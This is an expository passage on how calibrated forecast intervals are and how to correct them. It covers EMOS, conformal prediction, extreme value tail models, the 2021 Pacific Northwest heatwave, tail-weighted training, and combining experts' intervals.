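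Inconsistent widths can lower coverage even when intervals are wide enough on average. Suppose half of a forecaster's 95% intervals are 50% too narrow and the rest are 50% too wide. The average width is right, but coverage is only 83%, because widening an interval adds less coverage than narrowing it by the same amount removes. Soll and Klayman found that this effect explained part of the overconfidence they measured, though narrow intervals were the main cause.

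Overconfidence also depends on the difficulty of the task. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest. Researchers who pick obscure or surprising questions will therefore find more overconfidence than a user would see in everyday work.

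Some forecasters are well calibrated. In 1977 the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler reported a test of weather forecasters' intervals for temperatures. Across 432 forecasts, the 50% intervals contained 54% of outcomes and the 75% intervals contained 79%. Weather forecasters predict the same kind of quantity every day and see the result the next day. Finance chiefs who forecast annual returns see only one result a year, and people who forecast record floods may never see one occur.

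Other intervals are too wide. Banks' value-at-risk figures were usually too cautious in calm markets, and the 80% intervals from the earlier version of NanoForecast contained 90% of outcomes. In the disk study, every version of the model forecast more than five times as many failures as occurred for drive models new to the fleet, yet about 96% of the outcomes fell inside the 95% intervals. The width of those intervals accurately reflected how little anyone knew, but a manager who stocked spares for the upper end would have bought far too many.

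The disk forecasts that assumed independent failures had intervals that were much too narrow for some drive models and about right for others. Tripling the width of every interval would have brought coverage for the well-documented models close to 95%, but would have made the intervals for rarely failing drives useless for planning.

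## Widening and correcting intervals that are too narrow

A forecaster can use a record of past errors to work out which intervals to widen, by how much, and whether to shift them too.

### Correcting forecasts from past errors

A forecaster can start by dividing each past error by the standard deviation stated at the time. If the stated spread was right, these ratios have a standard deviation of 1. If their standard deviation is 1.5, the forecaster should multiply future standard deviations by 1.5. If the average ratio is far from zero, the forecaster should also shift the center of future intervals.

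This assumes that future errors will resemble past ones and that every forecast has the same fault. Where the faults differ, as they did between disk models, the forecaster can calculate a separate factor for each group, but the groups soon become small. A factor calculated from 100 independent, normally distributed errors will typically be off by about 7%, and one from ten errors by about 22%.

Weather services often correct their ensembles with a method called ensemble model output statistics (EMOS), which adjusts the center and the spread together. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds*, apply it to an 18-member ensemble from the UK Met Office:

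1. Collect past ensembles and the wind speeds that followed, and calculate each ensemble's mean *m* and standard deviation *s*.
2. Assume that wind speed follows a normal distribution cut off at zero, with center μ = *a* + *bm* and spread σ given by log σ = *c* + *ds*.
3. Find the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that give the lowest average CRPS on the past forecasts.
4. Put the *m* and *s* of each new ensemble into the two formulas.

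They also add terms for the time of year and fit one set of values to each group of stations with similar winds. Suppose the fit gives *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.9, *c* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.25. An ensemble with a mean of 12 m/s then has a corrected center of 11.3 m/s. The corrected spread is 1.7 m/s if the members have a standard deviation of 1 m/s, and 2.2 m/s if their standard deviation is 2 m/s. The correction widens the narrow ensemble by 73% and the wide one by only 11%, whereas multiplying by a single factor would widen both by the same percentage.

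A statistical correction helped the physics-based ensemble with record heat, but the corrected ensemble forecast too many records. EMOS can also fail because of the distribution chosen. Ordinary outcomes make up most of the past data, so they largely determine the fitted values, and the tail follows from the assumed shape of the distribution, as it did in the logistic rain forecasts for central Europe.

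### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids choosing a distribution by using only the ranks of past errors. The basic version, split conformal prediction, works with any forecasting model:

1. Fit the model to one part of the data.
2. Use it to forecast the other part, which contains *n* calibration cases, and sort the sizes of the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For an interval that may miss with probability α, take the error whose rank is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
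4. Add that error to each new forecast and subtract it to get the two ends of the interval.

*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) describes this as a way to choose a safety margin directly from prediction errors on held-out data.

Suppose a river forecaster has nine calibration cases, with errors of 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 1.8, 2.2, 2.9, 3.6, 4.8 and 7.5 feet, and now forecasts a crest of 49 feet. For an 80% interval, (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so the forecaster uses the eighth error, 4.8 feet, and the interval runs from 44.2 to 53.8 feet. A 90% interval uses the ninth error, 7.5 feet, and runs from 41.5 to 56.5 feet.

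The method works because the next error is equally likely to take any of the ten possible places among the nine old ones, and in eight of those places it is no larger than the eighth-smallest old error. The new case must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. The errors don't have to be normally distributed, and the model doesn't have to be good, though a bad model will get wide intervals. On the estimation questions in FermiEval, Epstein and colleagues used a conformal adjustment to raise the coverage of language models' 99% intervals from 65% to about 99%.

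#### The limit in the tail

A 95% interval for the same river would need the error at rank 9.5, rounded up to 10, but there are only nine errors. The next error has a 1 in 10 chance of being the largest so far, and we can't tell from the ranks of the old errors how large it would then be. Only an infinitely wide interval is therefore sure to contain 95% of outcomes.

In general, the next error exceeds all *n* calibration errors with probability 1/(*n* + 1), so the method gives no finite interval when the target miss rate α is smaller than that. A 99.9% interval needs at least 999 calibration cases, or about four years of a bank's daily forecasts.

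Even with 999 cases, the largest error alone determines the width of a 99.9% interval. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) points out that the promised coverage is an average over all the calibration sets a forecaster might have drawn. The distribution it gives implies that the interval would miss more than twice as often as promised for about 14% of those sets.

Coverage is also an average over all kinds of cases. The river forecaster's interval is equally wide in dry and snowy years, so it may contain nearly every outcome in dry years and far too few in snowy ones. A variant called conformalized quantile regression starts from a model's own interval, whose width can vary with conditions. It measures how far each past outcome fell outside that interval, using negative distances for outcomes inside it. It then ranks these distances and moves both ends of the new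 interval by the distance at the chosen rank. Even so, coverage in snowy years still depends on how good the model is.

#### When the data change over time

If conditions are changing, the old errors are no longer exchangeable with the next one. The forecaster can respond by giving more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the next case, usually the recent ones. This lowers the highest level at which the interval is finite, because that level now depends on the sum of the weights instead of *n*. If the latest case has a weight of 0.99 and each earlier one counts 1% less than the case after it, the weights never add up to more than 99. The forecaster then can't get a finite interval above the 99% level, however long the record is.

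In 2021 the statisticians Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the level after every outcome. If α is the target miss rate and α*_t* the rate used at time *t*, then

α*_t*₊₁ = α*_t* + γ(α − miss*_t*), where miss*_t* is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise

With a target miss rate of 10% and a step size γ of 0.05, one miss lowers the rate used to set the next interval from 10% to 5.5%, which widens that interval. Each hit raises the rate by half a percentage point, so nine hits undo one miss. Over a long period, the share of misses approaches 10% even if conditions change.

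But three misses in a row would lower the rate to −3.5%, and the next interval would be infinite. For a 99.9% interval with the same step size, a single miss would lead to nearly a thousand infinite intervals in a row. The long-run guarantee also allows hits in calm periods to make up for misses in a crisis such as March 2020.

### Modeling the tail

To get a finite interval beyond the record, a forecaster has to assume something about the shape of the tail. Extreme value theory supplies an assumption with a mathematical justification. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, compare it to the central limit theorem, which explains why so many averages are roughly normal. For most familiar distributions, the outcomes above a high threshold *u* approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

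P(*X* > *x*, given *X* > *u*) ≈ [1 + ξ(*x* − *u*)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures how far outcomes typically go beyond the threshold, and the shape parameter ξ determines how quickly the tail thins out.

- If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, with a tail index of 1/ξ.
- If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−(*x* − *u*)/σ), and the tail is exponential.
- If ξ is negative, no outcome can exceed *u* − σ/ξ.

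The forecaster chooses a threshold, fits σ and ξ to the outcomes above it, and solves for the level with the desired probability. If outcomes pass *u* with probability *p_u*, the level they pass with a smaller probability *p* is

*u* + (σ/ξ)[(*p_u*/*p*)^ξ − 1]

Suppose a river passes 6.0 m in one year in ten and σ is 0.5 m. The table shows how much the answer depends on ξ.

| Shape ξ | 1-in-100-year level | 1-in-1,000-year level | 1-in-10,000-year level | Highest possible level |
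|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 6.9 m | 7.5 m | 7.9 m | 8.5 m |
| 0 | 7.2 m | 8.3 m | 9.5 m | None |
| 0.2 | 7.5 m | 9.8 m | 13.5 m | None |

The three shapes differ by about half a meter at the 100-year level, which is less than the forecast errors at Grand Forks, and by more than 5 meters at the 10,000-year level.

A short record isn't enough to distinguish these shapes. With *k* independent outcomes above the threshold, the usual estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√*k* when *k* is large. If ξ is really zero, 50 outcomes give a 95% confidence interval from about −0.28 to 0.28, which is wider than the range in the table. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take nearly 400 outcomes. Lowering the threshold gives more outcomes, but the formula may not hold so far from the extremes. Wang's *On reducing bias at high return levels for extreme value analysis* cites a 1975 finding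 that estimates of the 1,000-year wind speed from about 20 years of records could be wrong by a few hundred percent.

Using only the best estimate of ξ would again make the intervals too narrow, so Bayesian methods average over the plausible values. Suppose the three shapes in the table are equally likely. The chance of passing 9.5 m is 1 in 10,000 under the middle shape, but the average over all three is about 1 in 2,100, because the heavy tail raises the chance far more than the bounded one lowers it. In *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions* (2012), a Bayesian fit gave the best peak-wind forecasts overall, while fitting by the CRPS gave the best forecasts for high thresholds.

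### The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the northwestern United States and western Canada broke records by several degrees. Lytton, British Columbia, reached 49.6 °C, a Canadian record. *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast* (Philip, Kew and colleagues, 2022) uses daily maximum temperatures averaged over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. The hottest day of 2021 reached 39.7 °C by this measure, and the previous record was 34.0 °C.

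They fitted a generalized extreme value distribution, which is the counterpart of the generalized Pareto for yearly maximums and has the same shape parameter. Its center rose with global temperature. The fit described the years up to 2020 very well, but its shape parameter of about −0.4 put the highest possible temperature at 35.5 °C. The heatwave that had just happened was therefore impossible under this model. Fischer, Beyerle and colleagues (2023), in *Storylines for unprecedented heatwaves based on ensemble boosting*, reached the same conclusion for five-day heat, with a limit of 33.6 °C.

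Philip and colleagues gave the 35.5 °C limit an uncertainty of ±1.3 °C, or two standard errors. The observed temperature was more than six standard errors above the limit, so this interval was also much too narrow, at least if 2021 came from the same distribution as earlier years. "We've dialed down our certainty," co-author Geert Jan van Oldenborgh told Inside Climate News in *A Week After the Pacific Northwest Heat Wave*.

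They then tried two other ways of fitting the distribution.

| Fit | Shape parameter | How often such heat returns |
|---|---|---|
| Data to 2020 | About −0.4 | Never |
| Data to 2020, but rejecting any fit that makes 2021 impossible | About −0.2 | At least 10,000 years apart |
| Data including 2021 | Between −0.5 and 0 | About 1,000 years apart, and at least 100 |

With a scale of 1.5 °C, a shape of −0.4 puts the upper limit 3.75 °C above the distribution's center, and a shape of −0.2 puts it 7.5 °C above. A modest change in the shape, which 71 years of data barely determine, can therefore change a temperature from impossible to very rare.

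Philip and colleagues chose the third fit but found none of them fully satisfactory. The heatwave may have been bad luck, or may have involved processes that had never affected earlier heatwaves there, in which case no one could have estimated its probability from the old data. They also note that scientists study a region because something extreme happened there. The world's land could hold about 60 separate heatwaves of this size, so if each area has one every 1,000 years, one should occur somewhere about every 15 years.

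#### Testing the method where the answer is known

In *The Effect of a Short Observational Record*, Zeder, Sippel and colleagues (2023) checked whether the method itself was at fault by applying it to climate simulations. According to the conference version, *A systematic evaluation of return period estimates from short observational records* (Zeder, Sippel and Fischer, 2023), they pooled 84 simulations from one model and 90 from another to find the true 100-year temperature, then fitted the usual distribution to 71 years from a single simulation, as if those were the only data.

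*Are return period estimates from observational records reliable for low-likelihood heatwave events?* (Zeder, Sippel and Fischer, 2023) shows that short records tended to give return levels that were too low, so very hot events looked rarer than they were. The bias disappeared with larger samples and grew worse as the climate warmed. Including the event that prompted a study introduced another bias. A Bayesian fit removed part of the bias. The paper also warns against the common symmetric confidence intervals, which are misleading for these distributions.

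#### More data, or a different model

Pooling data from many weather stations is one way to learn more about the tail. In *Explaining the unexplainable*, Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) fitted one model to data up to 2020 from 438 US stations, allowing for heatwaves that affect many stations at once. The model's estimated upper limits were above the 2021 temperatures at more than 96% of stations, whereas many of those temperatures exceeded the limits estimated from single stations.

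This is a real improvement, but it's a weak test of a forecast, because a model with no upper limit would have passed at every station, however badly it estimated the probabilities. The model also used the average drought and ocean conditions for the summer of 2021, which planners could not have known years in advance.

In *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution*, Krakauer (2024) removes the distribution's hard upper limit and finds that this improves forecasts of extreme heat and sea levels. Removing the limit seems a sensible default for a user with a very low cost-loss ratio, because a wrong limit assigns zero probability to events that could happen, and no user would then pay for protection against them.

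Fischer and colleagues used a climate model instead of extrapolating from the record. In 930 simulated years, no heatwave was as extreme as the real 2021 one relative to normal variability. They then took five of the hottest simulated heatwaves and restarted the model from points between five days and about three weeks earlier, at least 100 times from each point, with tiny random changes. The hottest reruns exceeded the original simulated heatwaves by 1.1 to 4.5 °C, and four of the five exceeded the real one relative to normal variability. The method shows what the model's physics allows, but it doesn't directly give a probability and depends on one model being right. *How unexpected was the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave?* uses a large set of simulations with the same model and estimates that temperatures this far from normal occur about once in 100,000 years.

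Weather forecasters had a much easier task because they started from the actual state of the atmosphere that month, while the fitted distributions were based only on past maximums and the warming trend. *The unprecedented Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021* reports that ordinary forecasts gave advance notice of the event and that longer-range ones showed a raised chance of extreme heat 10 to 20 days ahead.

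### Conformal intervals with a fitted tail

Pasche and colleagues combine conformal prediction with the generalized Pareto distribution. They fit the distribution to the largest calibration errors, typically the top 5%, and use it to estimate the error quantile that is too extreme to find by ranking the errors. Because this estimate is uncertain, they use the upper end of its confidence interval. For a 99.9% prediction interval, they can use the upper end of a 99.95% confidence interval for the 99.95% quantile, since 0.9995 × 0.9995 is just over 0.999.

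In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases, the tail estimate without this margin often gave too little coverage. The most cautious version almost always reached its target coverage, even at levels where ordinary conformal intervals were infinite, but its intervals were wider than necessary at the less extreme levels. In the most extreme setting, a 99.999% interval from 1,000 cases, the calculation failed in up to 85% of runs and a simpler method had to replace it.

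They also forecast the next day's flow of the Aare, a river that has repeatedly flooded Bern. They trained several models on data from 1939 to 1951, then used ten years for calibration and 38 for testing. The models' own quantiles usually gave too little coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction corrected this shortfall at the two lowest levels tested, worsened it at the next few, and gave infinite intervals at the two highest. The version with a fitted tail met its target at every level, including 99.99%, without excessively wide intervals.

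At 99.99%, however, a correct forecast would miss only 1.4 times in 38 years on average. A forecast that missed twice as often as it should would still have at most one miss in about 23% of such periods, so the test can't confirm coverage at this level. Pasche and colleagues also left out the years after 1999 because the distribution of the flow had changed substantially. The fitted tail removes the sample-size limit, but the method still assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the confidence interval for the tail is right.

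### Training a model for the tail

Forecasters can also change the score a model is fitted to minimise. Giving more weight to cases with extreme outcomes, however, recreates the forecaster's dilemma. When Wessel, Ferro and colleagues multiplied each CRPS by a weight that grew with the observed wind speed, the model's CRPS on extreme cases improved by 26%, but it forecast extremes far too often and its Brier score for their occurrence was 18% worse.

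The threshold-weighted CRPS is safe to train on because it is proper. With the threshold at each station's 90% quantile, training on it improved that score by an average of about 1.3%, but made the ordinary CRPS 3.6% worse for the normal distribution and 2.9% worse for a logistic one. Training on a weighted sum of the two scores kept most of the tail improvement and worsened the ordinary CRPS by about half as much. The gain also depended on pooling stations, since models trained on individual stations with 21 months of data showed little benefit.

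These results suggest that a distribution with only a center and a spread can't fit both ordinary and extreme winds. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) therefore tested more flexible models on the same 124 stations, using forecasts three days ahead. They compared EMOS with a neural network that predicts the center and spread, and with a generative model that produces 250 possible wind speeds. They trained the models on the CRPS plus either the threshold-weighted CRPS or a direct penalty for tail miscalibration, meaning errors in forecasting how often winds would exceed 12.5 m/s and by how much. The table shows the changes compared with training on the CRPS alone.

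| Model | Added to the CRPS | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Tail penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.8% worse |
| EMOS | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.1% worse |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.1% worse |
| Neural network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.1% worse |
| Generative model | Tail penalty | 57% lower | 42% higher | 1.0% worse |
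| Generative model | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.2% worse |

The 187% is less serious than it looks, because the EMOS forecasts were already well calibrated overall and the tail improved by more in absolute terms than the rest deteriorated. Still, adding the threshold-weighted CRPS looks like the better default, because it cut tail miscalibration by almost half for every model and made ordinary forecasts only slightly worse.

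Using a flexible model was not enough to calibrate the tail. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues trained each of the two flexible models 100 times with different random starting values. The CRPS barely changed between runs, but tail calibration varied widely, and for the neural network it ranged from reasonably good to very poor. A developer who trains one network and checks only its CRPS could therefore miss a poorly calibrated tail.

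The 12.5 m/s threshold is only about the 97.5% quantile, so these results concern winds that occur about one time in forty. Higher thresholds would leave too few cases for training and testing, and users who need the 99.9% quantile still have to rely on a tail model.

### Improving people's intervals

People rarely have a long enough track record for any of these methods, so the easiest fix is to change how the questions are asked. In Soll and Klayman's study, asking separate questions reduced overconfidence. An interviewer could therefore ask a river forecaster first for a level the crest has only a 5% chance of falling below, then for a level it has only a 5% chance of exceeding, and then for the median.

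Winman and colleagues found that people are better at judging a given interval than at producing one, so a second question can check a forecaster's answers. Suppose the forecaster answers 44 and 54 feet, and later puts the chance of a crest above 54 feet at 15%. The second answer conflicts with the first and is probably more reliable, so the upper end should move up. In 2010 Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge extended this approach by having people divide 100% among ranges that covered every possible value. Intervals calculated from those probabilities contained the truth more often than intervals people gave directly, but sometimes still not often enough.

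Feedback also helps. Alpert and Raiffa's participants gave wider intervals after seeing how often their earlier ones had missed the correct answer, but far more than 2% of answers still fell outside their 98% intervals. Forecasters of rare events see few results, but they can get more feedback by practicing on past cases whose outcomes they don't know.

#### Combining several forecasters

Two common ways to combine intervals give different results. Suppose one expert forecasts a crest of 48 feet and another 54, both with normal distributions and a standard deviation of 2 feet. Averaging the ends of their 90% intervals gives 47.7 to 54.3 feet, which is no wider than either original. Averaging the probabilities they assign to each crest height gives a 90% interval of 45.4 to 56.6 feet, which is wider because it includes the disagreement between the experts. The first method ignores that disagreement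 and leaves a 5% chance of a crest above 54.3 feet, although the second expert puts that chance at 44%.

Which method is better depends on why the experts disagree and on whether their own intervals are too narrow. The table shows the coverage of 90% intervals for a hypothetical outcome that is the sum of three independent, equally variable parts. Two experts each know one part. In the first two rows they know different parts, and in the third they know the same one.

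| Experts | Each alone | Averaging the ends | Averaging the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, with different information | 90% | 94% | 96% |
| Intervals half the right width, different information | 59% | 66% | 77% |
| Intervals half the right width, same information | 59% | 59% | 59% |

If the experts are calibrated, both methods make the interval too wide. The average of the two forecasts is more accurate than either one because it uses both experts' information, but the combined interval doesn't narrow to reflect this. Averaging probabilities makes the interval even wider because it also adds the disagreement between the experts. If the experts are overconfident, the extra width helps, though not enough here to restore 90% coverage. If both experts rely on the same information, their forecasts agree and averaging changes nothing.

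With enough past results, a forecaster can average the experts' intervals first and then correct the width of the combined intervals. Rare disasters provide too few results for this, and the method of combining forecasts can change what users do. Suppose nine experts put the chance of a levee failing at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 10%. The average is about 1.1% and the median is 0.1%, so a town with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5% should protect itself if it uses the average but not if it uses the median. The tenth expert may have noticed a fault in the rating curve or may give a high probability every spring. The town should ask the experts for their reasons before combining their forecasts.
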